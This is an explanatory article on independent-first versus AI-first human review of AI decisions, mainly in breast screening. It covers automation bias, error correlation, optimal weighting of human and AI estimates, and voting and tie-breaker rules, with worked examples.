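# Independent human review when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

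## Independent-first review and the case against it

Independent-first review is a way of checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system's work in which a human reviewer examines a case and records an answer before seeing the AI's conclusion. It is also called human-first review, two-step review or AI as second opinion. The alternative is AI-first review, in which the reviewer sees the AI's output before or while forming an answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes these as the two workflows that AI-assisted decisions often follow.

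The practice predates AI. According to Imperial College London, two readers, usually specialist radiologists, assess each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in British breast screening. Screening centres differ on whether the second reader may see the first one's decision. AI is now being added to this process, and nobody has settled at what stage to use it. University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a trial with three groups: ordinary double reading, AI used after the human expert has looked, and AI used before. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, gives its size as 660,000 women.

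### Why the second look has to be a separate one

Suppose an image classifier reads 1,000 mammograms and gets 950 right, while a radiologist reading the same scans alone gets 880 right. Their solo accuracies are then 95% and 88%. (The figures are invented.) If the radiologist checks the classifier by looking at each of its answers and going along with it, the review catches none of its 50 errors. Suppose instead that the radiologist reads the scans without seeing the answers, and is just as accurate on the scans the classifier got wrong as on the rest. The radiologist then gets 44 of those 50 right, and each of the 44 shows up as a disagreement that someone can look into.

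How many errors the reviewer catches depends on error correlation, the degree to which human and AI err on the same cases and in the same direction. The figure of 44 assumes a correlation of zero. If both miss the same faint tumours, so that 30 of the radiologist's 120 errors fall on scans the classifier also got wrong, the radiologist can catch only 20 of the classifier's errors.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when errors overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of true cases and raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. After two, it is 83.1% if the doctor and the AI make their errors independently, but still 6.5% if the doctor just repeated the AI's answer. Amin and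 colleagues use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent confirmation.

People tend to move towards an answer they have already seen. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records of 1.1 million women to compare readings where the second reader could see the first reader's decision with readings where the software hid it. When the first reader wanted a woman back for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed about 75% of the time if they could see that decision and 70% if they could not. The effect is modest, and differences between centres may explain part of it because the readings were not randomised. It still matters because the screening programme sends disagreements to arbitration, and a second reader who goes along with the first prevents that extra review.

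Suggestions labelled as AI can influence reviewers more strongly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions from a purported AI system, some of them wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. No group read the scans without suggestions, so harder scans could explain some of the drop. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers in which false AI findings swayed the inexperienced but did not change the ratings of the very experienced. Reduced attention may partly explain the effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists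 looked less at cancers when the AI had wrongly marked the scan as clear.

Blinding, which means withholding the AI's output until the reviewer has answered, removes this influence. The English screening software does this for human colleagues by displaying the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. But influence is only one source of correlated errors. The radiologist and the classifier look at the same image, and a tumour that barely shows on it is hard for both to detect. Even a blinded reviewer's errors will therefore usually not be entirely statistically independent of the AI's.

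### The objection

All this assumes that the reviewer's own answer is worth protecting. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, with uncorrelated errors, the blind radiologist disagrees with the classifier on 158 scans. The radiologist is right on 44 of these and the classifier on 114. If the classifier improves until it errs on only 10 scans in 1,000 and the radiologist stays the same, they disagree on about 128 scans, and the radiologist is right on about 9. The reviewer can change the outcome only when the two disagree, and in those cases the reviewer is now wrong more than nine times in ten. Giving the blind answer any general influence over the decision therefore makes decisions worse.

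People also tend to keep an answer once they have committed to it, so they give another judge's answer less weight than its accuracy deserves, which is known as advice discounting. Independent-first review has reviewers commit to their own noisy answer before they see the AI's. In the AI-first order, a lazy reviewer who copied the classifier every time would get 99% of the scans right.

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made the general case in *JAMA* in August 2026, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). Their analogy is chess, where computers first overtook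 the best players and later overtook teams of players and computers. Two of them have a financial interest: Neal Khosla runs a health-AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The four concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. That may be right, but it is a claim about what care should be, not about whether AI is more accurate. A more direct reply is that AI is not more accurate at some tasks. For instance, Dermatology Times reported in 2026 on a study in which experienced dermatologists still did better than AI on the complex and atypical skin lesions seen in everyday practice.

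Even where the reviewer is less accurate than the AI, the argument wrongly infers that the reviewer has nothing to contribute. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that a weak team member can still be valuable if that member's errors are independent of everyone else's. The reviewer contributes when their judgment gives information about the right answer beyond what the AI's judgment already gives. In the original example, the classifier has a 95% chance of being right. The radiologist's dissent lowers that chance to 72%, and the radiologist's agreement raises it to 99%. Dissent alone is still too weak to justify overturning the classifier, but it is a good reason to look again.

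Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose a way to measure this. They calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with both the AI's output and the human's answer than with the AI's output alone. A reviewer with low solo accuracy can score well by having information the AI lacks, such as what the patient said in the consulting room, while a highly accurate reviewer who relies on the same features of the same image as the AI can score close to zero.

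That difference is an upper limit, and real teams fall short of it. Amin and colleagues prove, for squared error and similar measures of loss, that the benefit a person gets from an AI equals the value of the information the AI adds minus a penalty for combining the two judgments badly. The same equation holds with the AI as the starting point. The objection, stated precisely, is that the team beats the AI only if the value of the reviewer's added information exceeds that penalty. The penalty comes from over-reliance (accepting wrong AI advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right AI advice). Blinding is a remedy for over-reliance. As the AI improves, wrong advice becomes rare and right advice common, so the same rate of under-reliance does more harm and the same rate of over-reliance does less.

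### Blinding, combining and deciding

The dispute often mixes three questions that a hospital can settle separately: whether to blind the reviewer to the AI's answer, how to combine that answer with the reviewer's, and who makes the final decision.

Blinding by itself cannot make a decision worse. If the radiologist records an answer and the hospital files it unread, the classifier's accuracy does not change, so the objection to blinding alone is that it takes up the radiologist's time. The hospital can also use the filed answers to find out what its radiologists add to the AI, which requires answers that the AI has not influenced.

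The objection becomes one about accuracy once the blind answer affects the outcome, and its strength depends on the rule for combining the two answers. The table shows the number of errors under four ways of settling the 158 disagreements between the 95% accurate classifier and the 88% accurate radiologist. Each total includes the 6 scans on which both are wrong.

| How the hospital settles a disagreement | Errors in 1,000 scans |
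|---|---|
| The classifier's answer stands | 50 |
| The radiologist's answer stands | 120 |
| A coin toss decides | 85 |
| A second radiologist, equally skilled and also blind, decides | 25 |

The radiologist's blind answers are the same in every row, but they more than double the classifier's errors under one rule and help to halve them under another. The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the two radiologists' errors are as unrelated to each other as to the classifier's, which is unlikely for people with the same training looking at the same picture. It still shows that a reviewer's low accuracy when working alone does not determine whether the review helps. When the answers are numbers, such as a probability of cancer, the hospital can instead average them and give the less accurate judge a small weight.

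The objection is strongest when the person who answered blind also has the final say, because they then have to judge a dispute in which they have already taken a side. In both AI-first and independent-first review, the human usually decides after seeing the AI's output. Humans also made the final decision after receiving the AI's input in more than 95% of the human–AI systems reviewed in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). Emanuel and his co-authors rely on that review for a conclusion about hybrids in general, but it mostly covers systems in which the human decides last.

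Law and custom often determine in advance who makes the final decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human expert can bear legal responsibility, and that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. Neither requires the first reviewer to make the final decision. The paper proposes a tie-breaker rule called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a human and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human decides. A human still approves every outcome, and nobody has to weigh their own answer against a machine's. The rule needs humans who are reasonably good at the task, and it did badly in a test where people working alone were barely better than chance.

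### Three comparisons

Arguments about whether human review "works" often depend on what the human-AI team is compared with. A study can compare the team with the human alone, the AI alone, or the same team working in the other order. A result from one comparison can't be used to infer the other two.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and made the first two comparisons on the same data. Human-AI teams did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Where the AI was the better judge, the loss was 0.54. In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points but left it 4 points below that of the AI alone.

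A team achieves complementarity only if it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. In the same series of experiments, teams sorting pictures of birds did so, scoring 90% against 81% for people and 73% for the AI, but the people were already better than the AI at this task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) objects that most of the pooled experiments never told participants whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The averages may therefore understate what practised teams can do.

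The comparison with humans alone is a weak test when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, because a reviewer can pass it by copying the AI. A radiologist who accepted all of the classifier's answers would improve from 88% to 95% without contributing anything.

Comparing the two orders has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't show whether either is more accurate than the classifier alone. Suppose the radiologist alone is 88% accurate and the classifier alone is 95% accurate. Together they reach 91% when the radiologist answers first and 93% when the classifier does. AI-first review wins, and both orders improve on the radiologist, but both are worse than the classifier alone. If the two team scores were swapped, independent-first review would win and still be less accurate than the classifier. If the hospital may let the classifier decide, either order has to beat 95%.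 If the law requires a doctor to decide, the hospital can't use the classifier alone, so the comparison between the two orders is the one that matters.

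## Weighing two numerical estimates of unequal accuracy

A hospital that averages the reviewer's number with the AI's has to decide how much weight to give the less accurate of the two. (Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged and need voting rules instead.) Suppose that an AI system and a radiologist each measure the diameter of a tumour on a scan. The AI is typically off by 1 mm, and the radiologist, working alone, by 2 mm. All the measurements in millimetres in this section are invented.

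### The best weights

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted 2001), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger studied this problem using two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They argued that people who want accuracy should not throw away the worse forecast, because it "nearly always contains some useful independent information". It may use facts that the better forecast ignores, or it may relate the same facts differently. In the second case, they warned, the combination is not always more accurate than the better forecast alone.

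Write σA for the spread (standard deviation) of the AI's errors, σH for the spread of the human's errors and ρ for the correlation between them. Assume for now that both are unbiased, meaning that neither measures too high or too low on average. If the human's answer gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the error of the combined answer has a variance (squared spread) of

w²σH² + (1 − w)²σA² + 2w(1 − w)ρσAσH

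The first two terms are the judges' own errors, each shrunk by its weight. The last term is the error they have in common. Plotted against w, the whole expression is a U-shaped parabola, and setting its slope to zero gives the weight at its lowest point:

w = (σA² − ρσAσH) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH)

Putting that weight back into the expression gives the smallest variance that any weighted average can reach:

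σA²σH²(1 − ρ²) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH)

Suppose the radiologist measures without seeing the AI's figure and the error correlation is 0.2. The numerator of the weight formula is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the denominator is 1 + 4 − 0.8 = 4.2, so the radiologist's weight is one seventh, or about 14%. If the AI's figure is 20 mm and the radiologist's is 27 mm, the hospital should record 21 mm. The error variance falls from 1.00 for the AI alone to 0.91, a reduction of about 9%, even though the radiologist's errors are twice as large as the AI's.

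If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the reviewer's estimate is always above zero, but it shrinks quickly as the reviewer's errors grow relative to the AI's. A reviewer whose errors are ten times as large as the AI's gets a weight of about 1% and reduces the variance by about 1%, which would rarely justify the reviewer's time.

### When the reviewer deserves no weight

The best weight for the reviewer's estimate reaches zero when the correlation between the reviewer's and the AI's errors, ρ, equals σA/σH. This happens at a correlation of 0.5 for the radiologist with a 2 mm error and 0.25 for one with a 4 mm error. The less accurate the reviewer, the lower the correlation at which their estimate stops improving the combined estimate.

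*Too similar to combine* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explains this threshold with an example. Suppose a judge takes somebody else's estimate and adds random noise to it. The judge's answer contains no new information, so its best weight is zero. The judge's errors have a correlation of exactly σA/σH with the errors of the original estimate. A reviewer's estimate should therefore get positive weight if its errors are less correlated with the AI's than a noisy copy's would be.

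If the correlation is higher still, the radiologist's best weight is negative. With a correlation of 0.8 and the radiologist's error still at 2 mm, that weight is minus one third. If the AI's figure is 20 mm and the radiologist's is 26 mm, the best estimate is 18 mm, which is below both. This is because the two usually err in the same direction and the radiologist usually errs by more, so a radiologist's figure well above the AI's suggests that both are too high.

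Negative weights are optimal only if the hospital knows the spreads and the correlation precisely. If the correlation is 0.95 and the AI has a 1 mm error, a radiologist with a 1.00 mm error gets a weight of 50%, one with a 1.05 mm error gets 2%, and one with a 1.10 mm error gets −38%. No hospital can measure its radiologists that precisely. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, which is called trimming. Radchenko and colleagues found that a cutoff of zero is not ideal, and that allowing slightly negative weights often improved combinations of economic forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. But those combinations draw on many forecasters, and a hospital with one reviewer should probably use zero when it calculates a negative weight.

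### The break-even for plain averaging

Plain averaging gives each answer a weight of one half, which makes the variance (σA² + σH² + 2ρσAσH)/4. Let r be σH/σA, the size of the human's errors relative to the AI's. Plain averaging beats the AI alone only if

r² + 2ρr < 3

For plain averaging to help, r has to be below 1.73 if the errors are uncorrelated and below 1.30 if their correlation is 0.5. The radiologist with a 2 mm error is too inaccurate for plain averaging even if their errors are uncorrelated with the AI's.

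Plotted against the reviewer's weight, the variance of the combined estimate is a parabola, so giving the reviewer twice the best weight produces the same variance as giving them none. Every weight in between gives a lower variance than the AI alone. The blinded radiologist's best weight is 14%, so the hospital gains from any weight up to about 29%. Plain averaging gives the reviewer a weight of 50%, so it helps only when their best weight is above 25%.

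*ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, compares AI forecasts with prediction-market prices, and the AI was the weaker judge. It uses the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. The market alone scored 0.176 and the average of four models scored 0.219. Weighting the two equally scored 0.189, and giving the models only 20% of the weight scored 0.179. A parabola fitted to these scores reaches its minimum when the weight on the models is close to zero or slightly below it, so hardly any positive weight on the models could have improved on the market alone.

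The models' typical error was only about 12% larger than the market's, but combining their forecasts with the market's was useless because the errors overlapped so much. The scores imply an error correlation of about 0.92. Some overlap is unavoidable in forecasts of yes-or-no events. Even if 70% is the right probability, a forecast of 70% is off by 30 points when the event happens, and so is every other 70% forecast.

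*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss where the human was the weaker judge. Large language models (LLMs), managers and three investors with business-school training ranked 30 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they expected each to raise. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the actual outcome, and the best investor's at 0.45. Combining these two rankings lowered the correlation from the model's 0.74 to 0.67, while combining the two best models raised it to 0.77, though that improvement was not statistically significant.

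The paper warns of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgment to a much better model makes the result worse. But thirty projects are too few to establish a drop from 0.74 to 0.67 with much confidence. The paper also covers only simple averaging and voting, so it does not show that giving the investor a small weight would have done harm.

### What blinding is worth under each rule

Now suppose the radiologist sees the AI's measurement before making their own. Their typical error falls from 2 mm to 1.2 mm because they rely partly on the AI's more accurate measurement, and the correlation between their errors and the AI's rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The table shows the error variance of the combined answer, scaled so that the AI alone has a variance of 1.00.

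| Weight on the radiologist's answer | Blinded radiologist | Radiologist who saw the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The best weight (14% if blinded, 8% if not) | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.44 |

With the best weights, blinding the radiologist gives a lower error (0.91) than showing them the AI's figure first (1.00), but with equal weights it gives a higher one (1.45 against 1.09). The errors are the same when the radiologist's weight is about 30%. The value of keeping the errors uncorrelated therefore depends on how the estimates are combined. A hospital that gives its radiologists a small weight should blind them, and one that lets the radiologist's own figure stand should show them the AI's figure first. In this example, a hospital that can give the radiologist no weight does better than one that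 gives equal weights, whether or not the radiologist is blinded.

The radiologist who saw the AI's answer adds almost nothing because their estimate is nearly the AI's answer plus random noise. If it were exactly that, with a 1.2 mm error, the correlation between its error and the AI's would be 0.83, and the actual correlation is 0.80.

This assumes that seeing the AI's answer destroys some of the radiologist's information, but it may not. Suppose the radiologist measures just as carefully as before, then always moves exactly halfway towards the AI's figure. The hospital can undo this by doubling the weight on the radiologist's answer, which brings the variance back to 0.91. Equal weights would now give 0.96, better than the AI alone, because the radiologist's own reading would get only 25% of the weight. In this case, blinding would not improve the result under the best weights and would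 worsen it under equal weights.

Real reviewers are unlikely to be so regular. Some will shift their estimates more than others, and by different amounts on different scans, so the hospital can't work out their original estimates. They may also look less carefully, as the radiologists did in the eye-tracking results described earlier. The value of blinding depends on how much information is lost in these ways, which a high correlation alone does not show.

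A less accurate partner can be the more useful one. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, combined human forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Here the humans were more accurate. Instructing the model to take a contrarian view raised its mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but changed the correlation between its errors and the humans' from 0.22 to −0.34. The combined forecast had an error of 0.00490 with the contrarian model and 0.00510 with the ordinary one, compared with 0.00524 for the human forecasts alone after correction for systematic error. The gains were small, and this was the only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and task that turned a positive correlation negative.

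*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found the same effect among AI models. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own but was the hardest model to replace in the best mixture, because its errors were the least correlated with the other models' errors.

People who combine numerical forecasts themselves mostly average them and pay little attention to whether the advisers used the same evidence, according to research reviewed in Strueder and Windschitl's *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*. In the paper's own experiments, two scouts predicted the result of a tennis doubles match. Participants became more confident when each scout had clearly watched a different player than when both had watched the whole team. So people can take independence into account when it is obvious. The scouts were both outside advisers, whereas a reviewer weighs an AI's answer against their own. Still,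 the results suggest that few people would arrive at a weight like 14% by intuition, so the hospital would have to calculate it.

### Why the best weights are hard to use

To calculate the weights, the hospital has to estimate both spreads and the correlation from past cases in which it later learned the right answer, and these estimates are noisy.

Economists have found for decades that weights fitted to past errors often fail to beat a plain average, even though they should. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of such results. For instance, in M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 data series, a plain average came third for yearly data against much more elaborate methods.

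Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues offer an explanation in *The forecast combination puzzle*. The formula for the best weights assumes they are known, but estimated weights vary with the cases in the sample. If the weight is estimated independently of the new answers, this variation increases the error variance by the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two answers. Equal weights are slightly wrong but avoid this increase. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that the estimated weight can even be further from the true best weight than one half is.

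Because of the extra term, a fitted weight beats the AI alone on average only if its standard error is smaller than the best weight. That means below 14 percentage points for the blinded radiologist and below 8 for the one who saw the AI's answer. If errors are normally distributed and keep the same pattern, this takes about a dozen past cases for the blinded radiologist and more than 300 for the other. The second number is so much higher because the gain is tiny and that radiologist's answers differ too little from the AI's to estimate the weight precisely. Blinding therefore makes the weight both larger and much easier to estimate.

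Whether the puzzle applies depends on how unequal the judges are. For two similar judges with errors of 1.0 mm and 1.1 mm and a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are 59% and 41%, and they reduce the variance only from 0.83 to 0.82 compared with plain averaging. The hospital would need more than 80 past cases before fitted weights could be expected to beat plain averaging. For the AI with a 1 mm error and the blinded radiologist with a 2 mm error, plain averaging gives a variance of 1.45 and the best weights give 0.91, and a handful of cases is enough for fitted weights to do better.

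The literature on the puzzle supports this limit. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises an earlier analysis by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, in which a plain average can beat a weighted one if the best weights are close to equal. That condition clearly holds for *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which averages ten forecasts per question from the same AI system, because the ten runs are equally accurate. The paper finds that average hard to improve on by taking a median or dropping the extremes. *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) warns that with fixed weights, a forecast that adds no information can make the combination worse. The success of plain averages is therefore not a reason to average a reviewer's estimate with that of a much more accurate AI.

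*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues instead that the usual statistical tests can't distinguish fitted weights from equal ones, because noise in the underlying forecasts can hide even large differences caused by the weights. If so, some reported wins for plain averaging may only be failures to detect a difference. A short hospital trial could likewise easily miss a real gain or loss from the reviewer.

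Smith and Wallis recommended a cruder rule that ignores the correlation and weights each judge by the inverse of their squared error, so the hospital has to estimate only the two spreads. With the blinded radiologist, who gets a weight of 20%, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.93, almost as good as the best possible. With the radiologist who saw the AI's answer, who gets a weight of 41%, the variance is 1.05, which is worse than the AI alone. People also ignore correlation, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect, and this mistake does much less harm when the radiologist is blinded. For a radiologist with a 2 mm error, the rule beats the AI alone when the correlation is below about 0.31.

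Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that a longer record makes the weights more reliable only if the pattern of errors stays the same, and that a shorter record may be better if the pattern changes. A hospital that replaces its AI model every few months will have few relevant cases, and the right weight will have changed while it was collecting them.

### Shared bias and extra reviewers

The figures so far assume that both judges are right on average. If both overestimate tumour size by 1 mm on average, so does every weighted average of their answers. The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, so it becomes 2.00 for the AI alone and 1.91 for the best combination with the blinded radiologist. The reviewer then removes 4% of the error instead of 9%. Blinding does not remove the shared bias if it comes from something both have learned, such as the same convention about where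 a tumour's edge lies. If the biases point in opposite directions, averaging cancels part of them.

Radchenko and colleagues show that biases of different sizes in the same direction can make the best weight for one estimate negative, even if the random errors are uncorrelated. If the AI's measurements are on average 1 mm too large and the radiologist's 3 mm too large, the radiologist's best weight is −11%. Subtracting known biases before averaging is better, and it raises the radiologist's best weight to 20%.

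Correcting one judge's estimates can reduce error more than adding a second judge's. Byun and Wilder also compared human and GPT-5 forecasts on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data series. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, the model's had 0.451, and the correlation between their errors was 0.963. The best correction of the human forecasts alone reduced their error to 0.154, and adding the model's forecasts by a cautious rule left it at 0.154. Most of the original human error was therefore systematic, and the high correlation suggests that the model's forecasts had much the same systematic error.

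Adding reviewers runs into the same limit. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a group of sources with correlated errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If k judges are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which approaches 1/ρ as k grows. Any number of judges is therefore equivalent to fewer than two independent ones when the correlation is 0.5, and fewer than 1.25 when it is 0.8.

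Suppose the hospital adds more blinded radiologists with 2 mm errors, which have a correlation of 0.2 with the AI's errors and 0.5 with one another's. With the best weights, one radiologist reduces the variance from 1.00 to 0.91, a second reduces it to 0.89, and no number of radiologists could reduce it below 0.84.

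## Yes-or-no decisions: votes, disagreement and tie-breakers

If the AI recommends calling a woman back for more tests and the radiologist doesn't, the hospital has to choose between the two answers. The less accurate judge's answer can still have some weight, as with numerical estimates, but here that weight matters only if it changes the decision.

### How much each vote should count

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best voting rule for a group whose members want the same thing but differ in how often they are right, such as the three department heads who manage a firm. They found that each vote should count in proportion to the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. For a voter who is right with probability p, the weight is

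w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The group adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) applies the same weights to votes among AI models.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof that the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. Suppose the AI says cancer and two reviewers say no cancer. Either the AI is right and both reviewers are wrong, or the other way round. If the three err independently and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the odds that the AI is right in this case are its usual odds of being right divided by those of each reviewer. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, so the side whose weights add up to more has the more probable answer, and no rule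 can do better than choosing the more probable answer every time.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI is right on 95% of scans and each reviewer is right on only 70%. These reviewers are less skilled than the radiologist in the earlier examples. The AI's weight is 2.94 and each reviewer's is 0.85. A single reviewer should never overturn the AI, and neither should three who agree, because their weights add up to only 2.54. Four who agree have a total weight of 3.39, which is enough to overturn it.

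Those four reviewers add little accuracy. If they all read the same 1,000 scans and overrule the AI only when all four disagree with it, they correct 12 of its 50 errors and introduce about 8 new ones. The hospital pays for 4,000 readings and ends up with about four fewer errors.

According to Berend and Sapir's *Between the expert and majority rules*, the best rule for three voters is always either to let the most accurate one decide alone or to take a simple majority. The majority is better when the two smaller weights together exceed the largest. Two radiologists who are each 88% accurate have a combined weight of 3.98, so a majority vote with the AI beats the AI alone. If the two reviewers are each only 70% accurate, their combined weight is 1.69, and the hospital should let the AI decide alone. Berend and Sapir also cite a calculation that the best voter should decide alone in about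 two thirds of three-voter groups whose accuracies are drawn at random between 50% and 100%.

Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption in the proof. If one answer is more common than the other, as "no cancer" is in screening, the hospital can adjust by adding a fixed amount to the total for the common answer. But it also has to know how accurate the voters are. An AI that got its last 20 scans right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite logarithmic weight. For short track records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. An AI with an estimated accuracy of 95% then gets 0.45 and a reviewer with 70% gets 0.20, so three unanimous reviewers could overturn the AI. They note that these weights can't make as much use of a single highly competent voter as the logarithmic ones do,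 which is a serious drawback when the AI is that voter.

A fixed weight also gives all of a reviewer's answers equal influence, although reviewers often know which ones are guesses. Suppose a reviewer with 70% accuracy overall feels certain about one scan in five and is right on 97% of those. The reviewer's weight on those scans is 3.48, enough to overrule the AI if the AI is no more accurate on them than usual. Letting the reviewer overrule the AI there removes about four errors per 1,000 scans overall, as many as four unanimous reviewers would remove. If the reviewer feels just as certain but is right on only 90% of those scans, the same policy adds ten errors.

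*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports that adding people's judgments to those of LLMs, weighted by confidence, improved predictions of the results of neuroscience studies, even though LLMs are more accurate than people at this task. The method works only if people are more accurate when they are more confident, and if people and LLMs make mistakes on different cases.

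### Disagreement as a signal

A reviewer who should never overturn the AI can still help to find its errors. In 1,000 scans, the AI with 95% accuracy and a blind reviewer with 70% accuracy disagree on 320. The AI is right on 285 of these and the reviewer on 35, so the disagreements contain 35 of the AI's 50 errors, or 70%. The AI is wrong on 11% of the scans where the two disagree, compared with 2% of those where they agree and 5% of all scans.

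| Reviewer's solo accuracy | Disagreements in 1,000 scans | AI errors among them (out of 50) | AI's error rate when they disagree | AI's error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 410 | 30 | 7% | 3% |
| 70% | 320 | 35 | 11% | 2% |
| 88% | 158 | 44 | 28% | 0.7% |

When the reviewer disagrees with the AI, the odds that the AI is wrong go up by a factor equal to the reviewer's odds of being right. For a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, that factor is 70/30, or about 2.3. For a reviewer who is right 50% of the time, it is 1, so the hospital learns nothing from a disagreement. That reviewer catches half of the AI's errors but also disagrees with half of its correct decisions.

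Correlated errors quickly make disagreement a weaker sign that the AI is wrong. Suppose the reviewer is still right on 70% of all scans but on only half of those the AI gets wrong. The AI's error rate when the two disagree then falls from 11% to 8%. If the reviewer is right on only 28% of the AI's errors, the rate falls to 5%, and disagreement no longer helps identify those errors, because the reviewer disagrees with wrong answers no more often than with right ones. This happens at an error correlation of only 0.21.

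An AI's disagreements with human readers can be useful even when most of them are false alarms. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI served as an additional reader and flagged 1,345 mammograms, about 12% of the total, for another human review. The reviewers called back 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. Fewer than 1% of the flags led to a cancer diagnosis, but the reviewers dismissed most of them quickly, often after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI could not consider. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 scans and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers.

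Yes-or-no questions also hide some errors, because an AI and a reviewer who are both wrong necessarily give the same answer. When they can name any of hundreds of diseases, two wrong answers seldom match, so almost all of the AI's errors show up as disagreements. This may be one reason independent judgments combine well in diagnosis. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of AI models beat 85% of human diagnosticians on average, but humans often knew the right diagnosis when the AI failed. Mixed groups with several humans and several AIs gave the most reliable results.

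### When a tie-breaker beats the AI alone

The tie-breaker rule, in which a second blind human settles disagreements, amounts to a majority vote among the AI and two humans, except that the hospital doesn't ask the second human when the first two votes agree.

Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the accuracy of each reviewer, and suppose that all three err independently. The final answer differs from the AI's only when both reviewers oppose it. This corrects an error if the AI is wrong and both reviewers are right, which has probability (1 − a)h². It creates an error if the AI is right and both reviewers are wrong, which has probability a(1 − h)². The rule beats the AI alone if the first probability is larger than the second, which rearranges to

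(h / (1 − h))² > a / (1 − a)

The square of the reviewers' odds of being right must exceed the AI's odds of being right. Taking logarithms gives Berend and Sapir's condition that the two smaller weights together exceed the largest.

Suppose two independent reviewers are each 70% accurate and overrule the AI only when both disagree with it. Each reviewer's odds of being right are 2.33 to 1. Squaring this gives 5.44 to 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84.5%, so the reviewers reduce errors only if the AI's accuracy is below that. An AI with 95% accuracy makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans. The reviewers would correct about 25 of them and create about 86 new ones, raising the total to 111.

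| Reviewers' solo accuracy | The rule beats the AI alone while the AI's accuracy is below | Accuracy of the rule if the AI is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 76% |
| 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 91% |
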